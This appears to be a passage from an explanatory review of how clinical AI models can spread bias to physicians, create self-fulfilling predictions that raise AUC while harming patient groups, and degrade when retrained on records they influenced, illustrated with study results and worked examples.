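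A doctor has years of training and would not abandon a diagnostic rule as easily as a volunteer who learned it minutes earlier. The system was also biased against a pattern of cells, not a group of people. Participants moved directly from one phase to the next, so the experiments don't show whether the errors would last a day or a month.

Physicians can struggle to learn from outcomes that contradict an AI system. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) found this in experiments where physicians saw a system's classifications of patients and the outcomes of giving or withholding a treatment. The physicians had little other information about the patients and only two options, whereas doctors in practice can draw on a patient's history and the course of the illness. Nobody told them whether the system had been validated, so they may have assumed that it had.

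### How a small bias can grow

Vicente and Matute invented the system's bias in their experiments. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) let a model learn a bias from people and then tested whether other people would learn it from the model. Their experiments had 1,401 participants in total, and none of the tasks were medical.

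In the main experiment, 50 people briefly saw groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image model on these judgements, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new groups of faces.

The model exaggerated the bias because the judgements were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels with the same small tilt towards "more sad", it reproduced the tilt without increasing it. When they trained it on random labels with that tilt, it called every group sad. Random labels contain no information about the faces, so the model matches them most often by always giving the more common answer. Clinical models may likewise exaggerate a bias most when their training labels are unreliable, though the experiment did not test this.

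A new set of 50 people then did the task with the model. They gave their own answer first, then saw the model's answer and could change theirs. Before using the model, they had chosen "more sad" about 50% of the time. By the final round, 61% of their first answers were "more sad". They were not simply copying the model, because they gave these answers before seeing its answers for the same faces.

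Other participants did the same task with answers from people instead of the model, and their bias did not grow. This was partly because the human answers were less biased than the model's. The label also mattered, since participants changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the model but in only 17% when the researchers presented the model's answers as another person's. The label made little difference to the physicians in Gaube's experiment, but there the alternative to AI was a human expert, whose opinion carries more weight than another participant's.

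A further experiment suggests that people may not notice that a model is influencing them. In it, 120 people estimated how many dots were moving to the right. A biased algorithm made their estimates more biased, and an accurate one made them more accurate. The two effects were about equally strong, but participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more.

Glickman and Sharot also tested social judgements with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. White men appeared in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. They asked 100 people to choose which of six people of different races and sexes was most likely to be a financial manager. Participants chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% afterwards. In a comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure hardly changed.

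Seeing these pictures therefore strengthened an association between a job and a race. A clinician who repeatedly sees a model rate a group of patients as dangerous or low-risk might learn to associate the group with that rating in the same way. However, clinicians see how some of their patients fare, which could correct the association. Glickman and Sharot also did not test how long the effects last.

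### Advice that does not depend on the patient's group

Other experiments gave physicians advice without a built-in bias against any group. For one of them, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) recruited 50 US physicians through Stanford University (*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*). This trial was separate from the one in which access to GPT-4 hardly improved physicians' diagnoses.

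Each physician watched a video of an actor playing a patient with possible heart trouble. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, both using the same script. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about urgency, risk and treatment. After each answer, they received help from GPT-4 and could change it. They read a prepared response for the first two questions and could ask GPT-4 whatever they wanted for the other two.

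| Patient in the video | Correct answers before GPT-4 | Correct answers after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% |

Accuracy rose by about 18 percentage points for both patients. The physicians were more accurate for the Black woman from the start, and this gap barely changed. An earlier study using the same videos had found a bias in physicians' answers, but this study did not find it. Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching, or that bias in such decisions is not consistent.

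The trial tested whether fair advice creates a gap, and it did not find one. The prepared response was the same for both patients, and when the researchers put the case to GPT-4 repeatedly, its suggestions did not vary with race or sex, so the physicians had no discriminatory advice to resist. With 25 physicians per patient and a single case, the trial could have missed a small change in the gap. Because every physician got help from GPT-4, some of the improvement may have come from having a second chance to answer.

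Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) studied a larger sample and found a less reassuring result. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians from 39 countries took part in an experiment with 364 images of skin disease. Physicians entered up to three possible diagnoses, then saw a model's suggestion and could add it to their list, make it their leading diagnosis or ignore it. They then learned the correct answer.

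Without the model, dermatologists listed the correct disease for 38% of images and primary-care physicians for 19%. Both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin. The gap was seven points among primary-care physicians who said most or all of their patients were white.

The model was about equally accurate on all skin tones. Its suggestions raised the share of correct leading diagnoses for the eight main diseases from 27% to 36% for dermatologists and from 13% to 22% for primary-care physicians. But for primary-care physicians, they also widened the accuracy gap between light and dark skin by five percentage points. The gap did not widen significantly for dermatologists.

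Groh and colleagues think primary-care physicians may know too little about how diseases look on dark skin to tell which suggestions they can rule out. The Lyme disease rash, for example, is typically red or pink on light skin but may look brown, black or purple on dark skin.

An invented example shows how a fair model could widen the gap in this way. A doctor correctly diagnoses 20 of 100 rashes on light skin and 16 of 100 on dark skin. The model suggests the right answer for half of the cases she gets wrong, which is 40 on light skin and 42 on dark skin. She recognises and accepts 20 of the 40 correct suggestions for light skin, but only 15 of the 42 for dark skin. If she never drops a correct diagnosis, she gets 40 right on light skin and 31 on dark skin. Patients of both skin tones are better off, but the gap has grown from four cases to nine.

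When the model was wrong, physicians in this experiment replaced a correct leading diagnosis with its suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases. But when none of their own diagnoses was right, dermatologists made the wrong suggestion their leading diagnosis in 10% of cases and primary-care physicians in 14%. Those patients already had a wrong diagnosis, but a different wrong diagnosis can lead to more harmful treatment.

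### Why the results differ

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers gave participants different kinds of advice. Goh and colleagues found no new gap when the advice was the same for both patients. Adam and colleagues also found no significant gap among clinicians who received unbiased advice, whether as instructions or as flags. The gap appeared when the advice varied with race and religion.

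The dermatology experiment shows that even unbiased advice can benefit one group more than another if clinicians are better at judging it for that group. This may not have happened in the chest pain trial because the script gave both patients the same symptoms, so GPT-4's advice was equally easy to check. In dermatology, the same disease can cause a rash that looks quite different on dark skin.

It is harder to explain why wrong advice was so damaging in the respiratory failure trial but did so little harm in the dermatology experiment. The physicians in the dermatology experiment committed to a diagnosis before they saw the model's suggestion, which may have made them less willing to give up a correct one. They also learned the right diagnosis after every image, so they could see how often the model was wrong. Hospital clinicians seldom get such quick feedback.

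Jabbour and colleagues' biased models also always erred in the same direction about the same kind of patient, while the dermatology model had no such bias by skin tone. Neither experiment varied the order of advice and answer or the amount of feedback, so it is unclear which of these differences mattered most.

When people judged faces for Glickman and Sharot, their first answers became more biased even though they always gave them before seeing the model's. They never learned which answers were right. Information about a model's errors may help even without feedback on each case. In experiments with an invented tissue-classification task, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) found that such warnings reduced how much of an AI system's bias people picked up.

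## How can a prediction that harms a group still look accurate?

Clinicians can learn from a model's mistakes only if patients' outcomes reveal them. But a prediction that changes a patient's treatment can also change the outcome, sometimes making the prediction come true. This can happen as soon as a hospital starts using a model, before anyone retrains it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) works out when such a model harms patients and still passes the usual tests of accuracy.

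### Radiotherapy for the wrong patients

Their main example is a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise using it less, so the centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. Researchers train a model on the centre's records to predict six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. In those records, patients with fast-growing tumours died sooner, so the model gives new patients with such tumours a lower chance of survival, and the centre stops offering them radiotherapy.

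However, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones. The centre now withholds the treatment from the patients who benefit and continues to give it to those who don't. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner than before, which widens the gap in survival that the model predicted. The model's AUC rises, so anyone who checks only the AUC will think the model is working well.

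The same mathematics applies if the groups differ in race or insurance rather than tumour growth. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that this can happen to a group whose past outcomes were worse because it received worse care.

### How 100 extra deaths raise the AUC

In an invented example, doctors at a hospital treat all their patients, 500 in group A and 500 in group B. 70% of group A and 50% of group B survive. A model trained on these records predicts a 70% chance of survival for everyone in A and 50% for everyone in B. Doctors decide to treat only patients with a good outlook, so they stop treating group B, and its survival rate falls to 30%.

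| | Doctors treat everyone | Doctors treat only group A |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors in group A | 350 | 350 |
| Survivors in group B | 250 | 150 |
| Deaths in both groups | 400 | 500 |
| Share of survivors who are in group A | 350 of 600 (58.3%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |
| Share of deaths that are in group B | 250 of 400 (62.5%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

In many pairs of a survivor and a patient who died, both have the same score, and the AUC counts each such tie as half. Van Amsterdam and colleagues showed in a 2023 preprint that when a model gives only two scores, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors with the higher score and the share of deaths with the lower score. Before the change, these shares are 58.3% and 62.5%, so the AUC is about 0.60. Afterwards both are 70%, so the AUC is 0.70.

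The 100 extra deaths explain the improvement. The model had given these patients the lower score, so it looks more accurate when they die than it did when they survived.

### The result in symbols

Let π₀(x) be 1 if doctors treated group x before the model and 0 if they did not, and let π₁(x) be the same for the policy based on the model. Let S₀(x) and S₁(x) be the share of group x that survives under the old and new policies. Finally, let e(x) be the effect of treatment, meaning the group's survival with treatment minus its survival without it. Then:

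S₁(x) − S₀(x) = [π₁(x) − π₀(x)] × e(x)

For group B in the example, this is (0 − 1) × 0.20 = −0.20, a fall of 20 percentage points.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful if S₁(x) < S₀(x) for some group, and self-fulfilling if its AUC under the new policy is at least as high as under the old one. They assume that:

- the model uses a single feature with two values, so there are only two groups;
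- doctors previously treated either everyone or no one;
- under the new policy they treat one group and not the other;
- the mix of patients stays the same.

Suppose doctors use a model to reserve treatment for the group with better predicted survival. The model is always self-fulfilling if treatment does not reduce survival in either group. It is also harmful if doctors previously treated everyone and the treatment helped the group that loses it.

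The proof works because only one group's treatment changes, so only that group's outcomes can change. If doctors used to treat everyone, the group that loses treatment already had lower survival. When its survival falls further, both of the shares that make up the AUC rise.

These conditions don't include the model's accuracy on past records, so a high AUC in the original data or at another hospital doesn't protect against this kind of harm.

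Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations to see whether the problem arises only with unusual treatments. It arose with moderate treatment effects, and even when treatment worked about equally well in both groups. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1 while patients did worse.

### When doctors had treated only some patients

Most prediction models learn from data in which some patients had already received treatment, as Krijthe, Peek and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*. The assumption that doctors treated everyone or no one therefore rarely fits real records.

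The invented hospital shows why the earlier policy matters. Suppose treatment raises survival from 50% to 70% in group A and from 30% to 50% in group B. In each row below, once doctors start using the model, they treat all of group A and none of group B, so survival becomes 70% in A and 30% in B.

| Whom doctors treated before | Earlier survival, A and B | AUC before and after | Change in deaths |
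|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70% and 50% | 0.60 and 0.70 | 100 more |
| Half of each group | 60% and 40% | 0.60 and 0.70 | None overall (50 fewer in A, 50 more in B) |
| No one | 50% and 30% | 0.60 and 0.70 | 100 fewer |

The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 every time, whether the new policy costs 100 lives or saves 100.

If doctors previously treated half of each group, using the model moves treatment from B to A without changing the total number of deaths. This cannot happen under the assumptions of van Amsterdam and colleagues, because harm to one group then always worsens the average outcome. A hospital in this position could monitor its AUC and total deaths and still miss the harm to group B.

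If doctors treated no one before the model was introduced, the model is not harmful by the formal definition, because neither group does worse than before. Using it saves lives, but it also doubles the survival gap between the groups from 20 to 40 percentage points, even though both would benefit equally from treatment.

Past discrimination can even create the entire difference between groups that the model learns. Suppose the two groups are equally ill, and in both, 70% of patients survive with treatment and 30% without it. Doctors have treated all of group A but only half of group B, so B's recorded survival is 50%. The model correctly predicts 70% and 50%, as in the first example. If doctors stop treating B because of the lower figure, its survival falls to 30%, and the AUC again rises from 0.60 to 0.70. Treating everyone in B would have raised its survival to 70%.

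*From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026), a review of models that predict the course of disease, warns that these models can predict well under existing care but fail when doctors use them to predict what would happen under a different treatment.

### When calibration stays perfect

Unlike the AUC, a calibration check in the invented hospital would show that group B did worse than predicted. The model predicts that 50% of the group will survive, but only 30% do once treatment stops. The check wouldn't show why, since the patients might have been sicker than before. The hospital might respond by lowering the prediction to 30%, which would restore calibration without saving anyone. Retraining on the new records could do the same automatically.

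Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved a result about models that stay well calibrated after doctors start using them. If a model is calibrated before its introduction, its prediction for each group equals S₀(x). If it is still calibrated afterwards, the same prediction also equals S₁(x), so the group's survival has not changed. By the equation above, either the group's treatment stayed the same or the treatment had no effect on its survival. They conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions.

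This conclusion is too strong in one respect, because it is based only on the outcome the model predicts. Suppose the cancer centre had stopped giving radiotherapy to patients with slow-growing tumours, who did not benefit from it. Survival would have stayed the same and the model would have remained calibrated, but these patients would have avoided the side effects.

The proof also assumes that there are only two groups, with different scores. In practice, many kinds of patients can share a predicted survival of 50%. If a new policy based on the model raises survival to 60% for half of them and lowers it to 40% for the other half, the average is still 50%, so the model looks perfectly calibrated.

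### When high-risk patients get more care

Many hospitals use predictions to give extra care to the patients who need it most. A good model used this way can appear to get worse. Suppose the invented hospital keeps treating everyone and gives group B an additional treatment, which raises the group's survival rate from 50% to 70% and prevents 100 deaths. Both groups now have the same survival rate, so the model's scores no longer distinguish patients who survive from those who die, and its AUC falls from 0.60 to 0.50.

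In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms*, Ian Simpson of the University of Edinburgh warned that hospitals might withdraw a beneficial model because its AUC dropped. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention that poor results like those of the Epic Sepsis Model could reflect a model's benefit, but they offer no evidence that this explains them. AUC can also drop because a model doesn't work well on new patients.

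Under their assumptions, the meaning of a change in AUC depends on whom doctors treat and what they did before:

| Whom doctors treat on the model's advice | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the best outlook | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with the best outlook | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at the highest risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
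| Patients at the highest risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

A model that directs a new treatment to high-risk patients can raise the AUC only if the treatment makes them worse. Such harm is less likely than the loss of an effective treatment, because regulators usually require evidence that a treatment helps on average. Van Amsterdam and colleagues intend the table for checking models that hospitals introduced without proper evaluation, and do not recommend it for testing new ones.

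Ewen Harrison, a surgeon at the University of Edinburgh, described a hypothetical case for the Science Media Centre in which a hospital introduces a model that predicts recovery after knee replacement. Doctors plan to offer intensive rehabilitation to patients with a poor outlook, but places are limited, so the hospital gives them to patients with a good outlook instead. Patients with a poor outlook then get fewer physiotherapy sessions and recover slowly, as the model predicted.

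### When clinicians override the model

The theorem assumes that doctors always follow the model. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) separates the steps between a prediction and an outcome. A clinician may follow or change the recommendation, and the hospital may be unable to carry out the resulting decision, for example because it lacks beds.

Suppose doctors in the invented hospital override the model and keep treating half of group B, chosen without regard to who would benefit. Group B's survival then falls to 40% instead of 30%, which means 50 extra deaths instead of 100, but the AUC still rises from 0.60 to 0.65. Doctors would prevent more deaths if they could recognise which patients needed the treatment to survive. In the crisis hotline experiment, however, clinicians largely followed a biased model when it gave them instructions.

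Hospitals need to record when clinicians use a model and what they decide. Without those records, nobody could tell whether a change in outcomes came from the model, from clinicians' changes to its advice or from a shortage of resources.

### Life support and hidden mistakes

Some real treatment decisions follow the same pattern as the radiotherapy example. For example, doctors use the Manchester score to avoid overtreating small cell lung cancer patients who have a poor outlook. The best evidence on how such decisions can hide mistakes comes from intensive care, where doctors may withdraw life support from a comatose patient because they expect severe brain damage.

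*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2022) describes an invented patient, Hans, who is 62 and in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Tests suggest severe brain damage, and his doctors and family decide to end life support. This may be a reasonable decision, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will find out, because his death will seem to confirm it.

In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, 38 experts reviewed 1,431 deaths after cardiac arrest at one centre to estimate how often patients like Hans might have recovered. In 867 cases doctors had withdrawn life support because of a poor neurological prognosis, and the other patients had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. In 63.8% of cases, at least one expert thought the patient had a 1% or greater chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive, and in 15.9% all the experts who reviewed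 the case thought so.

The typical estimate of these chances was below 1%, and at least one expert gave a chance of 10% or more in only 14.2% of cases. The experts knew the patients had died, and nobody could check their estimates against what would have happened with continued care. The researchers did not collect data on race, so the study can't show whether any mistakes fell more heavily on one group.

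Doctors' treatment decisions also affect what a model learns. Elmer, Kurz and colleagues (2023), in *Time to Awakening and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies after Cardiac Arrest*, used data on 1,254 comatose patients to compare two ways of predicting who would wake up. One model treated a patient's chance of waking as unknown once doctors had withdrawn life support because of a poor prognosis. The other counted these patients as having failed to wake, and it was systematically more pessimistic about the patients most likely to have life support withdrawn. Doctors who relied on the second model might withdraw life support from more of these patients.

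Evidence from patients who stayed on life support is more reassuring about careful prognosis. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 patients in Germany who were still comatose three days after a cardiac arrest. Doctors did not withdraw life support from any of them in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome, meaning at most moderate disability.

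Within the first week, 18 patients had exactly one unfavourable result on tests such as eye reflexes and brain activity, and five of them later had a good outcome. If doctors had withdrawn life support because of that one result, they would never have learned of the mistake. None of the 16 patients with at least two unfavourable results at two weeks had a good outcome. Sixteen patients are too few to rule out occasional errors, but Goetze and colleagues cite larger studies from South Korea and Italy in which combinations of two tests also produced no false alarms. Early withdrawal of life support was rare or absent in those studies.

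A self-fulfilling prediction is not always wrong, because many patients who died after doctors withdrew treatment would have done badly anyway. The risk of a hidden mistake seems greatest when doctors act early on a single sign. These studies examined doctors' prognoses, not AI models in use. They show how a treatment decision can hide an error, but not how often clinical AI causes such errors or whether it causes more of them in disadvantaged groups.

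The risk can also grow as medicine improves. *Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science* (2022) notes that a decision to limit treatment may be right when doctors make it but wrong once better treatment exists. A model trained on the old records would still predict a poor outcome, and doctors who believed it would not try the new treatment.

### Measuring outcomes instead of accuracy

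Van Amsterdam and colleagues want hospitals to measure how a model changes treatment and what happens to patients as a result. The simplest way is to compare outcomes before and after the model is introduced, but other things, such as staffing or the available drugs, may change at the same time.

They consider a cluster randomised trial the best test. Researchers randomly choose which clinicians get access to the model, then compare the outcomes of the two groups' patients. Such a trial in the first invented hospital would have shown that 60% of patients survived without the model and 50% with it, however good its AUC was.

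The trial must also compare outcomes within each group. In the hospital where doctors had treated half of each group, overall survival would be 50% with or without the model. Only the separate figures would show that survival in group B had fallen from 40% to 30%.

Small groups make this difficult. By a standard sample-size calculation, a trial would need about 90 patients from group B with the model and 90 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in survival from 50% to 30%. To detect a fall from 50% to 45%, it would need nearly 1,600 in each arm. A cluster trial would need even more, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes.

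*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) discusses the ethical dilemma of running a trial that withholds a model's recommended treatment from some patients to collect data unaffected by the model. Withholding the treatment is hardest to justify when there is already good evidence that following the recommendation helps. When the only evidence for a model is a high AUC, researchers don't yet know which patients in the trial are better off.

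When a cluster trial is impossible, van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest smaller clinical studies. They also recommend a different kind of model, which estimates each patient's outcome both with and without treatment. Such a model could have shown the cancer centre that patients with fast-growing tumours had the most to gain from radiotherapy. To build one, developers need large trials of the treatment, or records detailed enough to account for why doctors treated some patients and not others. Developers would still need to test whether patients do better when doctors use the model.

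## What happens when a model is retrained on decisions it influenced?

Developers retrain models because patients, treatments and record systems change. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026) simulated several years of predicting which children in an emergency department would need a hospital bed. The gap between predicted and actual admission rates averaged 3.1 percentage points with weekly retraining and 5.2 without any retraining.

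Hospitals use updated models. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) mentions that Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York updates its prostate cancer models every year. The Epic Sepsis Model was also updated after reports that it performed poorly.

When developers retrain a model, the new records they use include decisions the old model influenced, so the next version can learn the old one's mistakes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues showed that a model can harm patients even before anyone retrains it.

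### False alarms that become labels

George Adam led the first detailed simulation of this problem (he is not the Adam of the crisis hotline experiment). Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, used records of 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019. About 10% of the patients died. The simulation follows Challen and colleagues' example of a wrong prediction that comes true because doctors switch to palliative care. It works as follows:

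1. Train a model to predict death, and set its threshold so that it flags 20% of the patients who survived.
2. Apply the model to a new batch of patients.
3. Whenever it flags a patient who in fact survived, change the label to "died" with a probability equal to clinicians' trust in the model. At full trust, every false alarm becomes a recorded death.
4. Update the model with the altered records, and reset the threshold so that the false positive rate in the records is 20% again.
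5. Test the model on separate patients whose labels are unaltered, then repeat with the next batch.

When the model wrongly predicts that a patient will live, the records don't change, because the researchers assumed that such a patient would get treatment and die anyway.

In one experiment, a simple statistical model's false positive rate kept rising over about 50 updates, but its AUC stayed about the same.

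An invented example shows how resetting the threshold can cause this. Of every 1,000 patients in an intensive-care unit, 900 would survive with treatment. The model flags 180 of those 900. Clinicians believe every alarm and the 180 die, so the records show only 720 survivors, none of whom the model flagged. To restore a false positive rate of 20%, developers lower the threshold until the model flags 144 of the 720. In the next batch, it will flag 180 + 144 = 324 of the 900 patients who would survive, or 36%, although the rate calculated from the records is again 20%. The model still ranks patients in the same order, so its AUC is unchanged.

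If *f* is the actual false positive rate and *t* is clinicians' trust, the rate after the next update is 0.2 + 0.8 × *t* × *f*. The table shows the results for three levels of trust.

| Trust | At the start | After one update | After two | After three | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 28% | 31% | 32% | 33% |
| 80% | 20% | 33% | 41% | 46% | 56% |
| 100% | 20% | 36% | 49% | 59% | 100% |

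This example uses only the latest batch to set the threshold. George Adam and colleagues also used the original, unaltered records, which slows the rise.

### Trust and the choice to update

Across trust levels from 50% to blind acceptance, lower trust in the model slowed the rise in false alarms considerably. Clinicians' own error rate made little difference.

They also simulated clinicians who trust the model less as its false positive rate rises. This helped with one type of model but not with a random forest. The simulated clinicians judged the model by its errors on the original training patients. As developers kept resetting the random forest's threshold, it produced fewer false positives for those patients, so clinicians' trust rose when it should have fallen. Real clinicians could make a similar mistake if they relied on an old validation report.

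Another experiment compared a random forest trained on records from 1996 and 1997 with versions updated every year. Updating gave a much better AUC when the model had no influence on the records. But when the model's false alarms were recorded as positive labels, the original model, by then two decades old, did better than the updated one. Its training data was out of date, but the labels were correct. So AUC doesn't always stay stable in such a feedback loop.

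The updating method also mattered. Earlier research on the same hospital had recommended retraining on only the past year's data, because this adapted fastest when the hospital changed its record system in 2008. With feedback, that approach was one of the worst. Keeping the original training data slowed the rise in false alarms.

*A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) studies repeated learning in general. In its analysis, a feedback loop arises when people use a model's predictions heavily and follow them closely. The model's measured errors then shrink towards zero because the data increasingly consist of its own predictions. The paper tests this only on synthetic data.

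George Adam and colleagues call their simulation a worst-case analysis. If clinicians trusted the model fully and its false positive rate were 20%, a unit that would have had 100 deaths per 1,000 patients would have 280, and its staff would surely notice. A false diagnosis is easier to overlook. If a clinician accepts a wrong prediction of sepsis and writes it in the chart, the patient may recover, and the wrong label will stay in the chart.

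### When one group gets more false alarms

The published simulation did not split patients by group, so it doesn't show that retraining increases discrimination. Simple arithmetic shows how it could.

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients. In each group, 100 patients have the condition, and the records include all 100 cases. The model's false positive rate is 10% in group A and 20% in group B.

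| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 10% |
| False alarms among the 900 healthy patients | 90 | 180 |
| Recorded rate if 80% of false alarms become labels | 17.2% | 24.4% |
| Recorded rate if 30% of false alarms become labels | 12.7% | 15.4% |

At 80% acceptance, for example, 72 false alarms in group A are recorded as cases, bringing its total to 172. The groups are equally ill, but the records now show a gap of 7.2 percentage points. A model retrained on them would learn that group B is at higher risk, and a calibration check against the same records would not reveal the error. If clinicians accept fewer false alarms, the gap shrinks to 2.7 points.

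Leaving race out of the data might not prevent this, because a model can learn the same pattern from details associated with race.

Missed cases, like that of the man whose doctor ordered no blood culture, lower the recorded rates. Suppose instead that the model catches 90 of the 100 cases in group A and 70 of the 100 in group B, and that clinicians don't test 80% of the patients it misses. Eight cases in group A and 24 in group B then go unrecorded. The recorded rates are 9.2% and 7.6%, so group B, which the model already served worse, now looks healthier. The Boston simulation could leave out such cases because a hospital records a death whether or not anyone predicted it.

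### When a correct prediction disappears from the record

A good model can also damage its own training data. If it warns staff that a patient is likely to die and they save the patient, the records will show dangerous signs followed by survival. A model retrained on such records will underestimate how dangerous those signs are.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this with data on 130,000 patients from the same Boston hospital and from Mount Sinai's hospitals in New York. They divided each set of records into ten periods, trained a model on one period, simulated its use in the next, retrained it and continued. The "effective intervention rate" is the share of correct alerts that prevented the outcome.

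Even at 5%, the lowest nonzero rate the researchers tested, a model that predicted death in intensive care got much worse after one retraining. Its AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.82 for a model whose predictions had not influenced the records. The researchers reset the threshold each time to catch 90% of deaths, and the retrained model then correctly left 27% of survivors unflagged instead of 44%. Among 900 survivors, that would mean 657 false alarms instead of 504. The decline levelled off after two or three rounds of retraining.

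ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports results from the version of the study later published in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. After one retraining, the mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged.

The drop in AUC is surprisingly large for so few changed labels. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die and the model flags 90 of them. If 5% of those alerts are effective, staff save four or five patients. The simulation also included neglect, in which 1% of patients correctly rated as low-risk had a bad outcome. The model leaves 44% of the other 900 patients unflagged, so neglect adds about four deaths. Neglect could therefore change almost as many labels as prevention, and the drop may not be due to prevention alone.

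Vaid and colleagues criticise the earlier simulation for assuming unrealistic neglect and rigid obedience to wrong predictions. In that simulation, false alarms come true and the retrained model overestimates risk, whereas in theirs, correct alarms prevent deaths and the retrained model tends to underestimate risk.

One model can also affect the data for another. In the New York records, Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that warned of kidney injury, then trained a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. At an effective intervention rate of 5%, the kidney model removed 18 of these deaths from the records, and the new model's specificity was 58% instead of 63%. At 50%, it removed 185 deaths, and specificity was 54%. If a hospital replaces one company's model with another's, the first may therefore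 still affect the second.

This could undo efforts to help a disadvantaged group. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients in each of two groups would die without extra care. A hospital's programme prevents 10 deaths in group A and 40 in group B, so the recorded death rates are 9% and 6%. The retrained model rates group B as lower risk, although fewer patients die in that group only because the programme prevented more of their deaths. If the hospital uses the new scores to move programme places from group B to group A, more patients in group B will die. The New York simulation did not test this possibility.

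### Notes and images made by AI

Language models that draft clinical notes add text to the record directly, and other models then read it. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested whether a questionable diagnosis survives this process. They used 300 hospital admissions recorded before such models existed. They had one language model rewrite a passage from each patient's notes, with and without an added diagnosis, worded as a possibility, that the record did not support. A second model then summarised the hospital stay.

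Inserting the diagnosis caused it to appear in 24.6% of summaries when it often occurs alongside the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. Five other models repeated between 2.5% and 31.2% of the added diagnoses. The summaries nearly always kept the diagnosis as a possibility rather than stating it as fact. Standard quality scores hardly changed, so they would not have revealed the problem.

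A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and thought only 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported. Seven of those reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or different treatment.

The experiment involved reading rather than retraining, so an error can pass from one model to another without anyone updating either. It did not compare patient groups, but Omar and colleagues found that some language models recommend mental health assessments more often for gay and transgender patients. If such a model wrote "possible anxiety disorder" in a patient's notes, a later model without that bias could still repeat it.

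In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write reports on 9,781 chest X-rays. They then trained a second copy of the original model on the first one's reports, a third on the second's, and so on. Every copy saw the real X-rays, but only the first learned from reports written by people.

After four rounds, the share of reports with no acute finding despite a dangerous abnormality rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The number of different words in the reports fell from 8,186 to 94. However, the paper's figures for collapsed lungs conflict. In one analysis, the last model detected 30% of them, but in another it reported a collapsed lung in 95% of all images.

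He et al. also trained a model to generate artificial chest X-rays, then trained new versions on the artificial images. Men made up 53% of the patients in the real images and 70% of those in the fourth round of artificial ones. Ages also became concentrated around 60. This is the most direct evidence that repeated retraining can reduce a group's share of medical data. The researchers expect a diagnostic model trained on the fourth-round images to perform worse for women, but they did not test whether it would miss more disease in them.

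These experiments are much more extreme than ordinary hospital practice. Each round after the first discarded all human-written reports or real images, and no doctor corrected anything between rounds. He and colleagues acknowledge that real records may be contaminated more gradually.

### How much of the loop appears in real care

Scotland's national health service uses a model, SPARRA, whose training data may already have been influenced by an earlier version. SPARRA estimates almost every resident's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year. Family doctors have been able to see version 3's scores since about 2012. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes version 4, which was trained on records of 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018, when version 3 was already in use.

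If doctors helped high-risk patients avoid admission, version 4 could learn to score similar patients as lower-risk than they are. In version 4, living in one of the most deprived areas rather than one of the least deprived generally adds as much risk as being 10 to 40 years older. Successful help for patients in deprived areas could weaken the link between deprivation and admission in the records, and a later model might then direct help elsewhere. Liley and colleagues explain the general mechanism but did not measure how much version 3 had changed the data.

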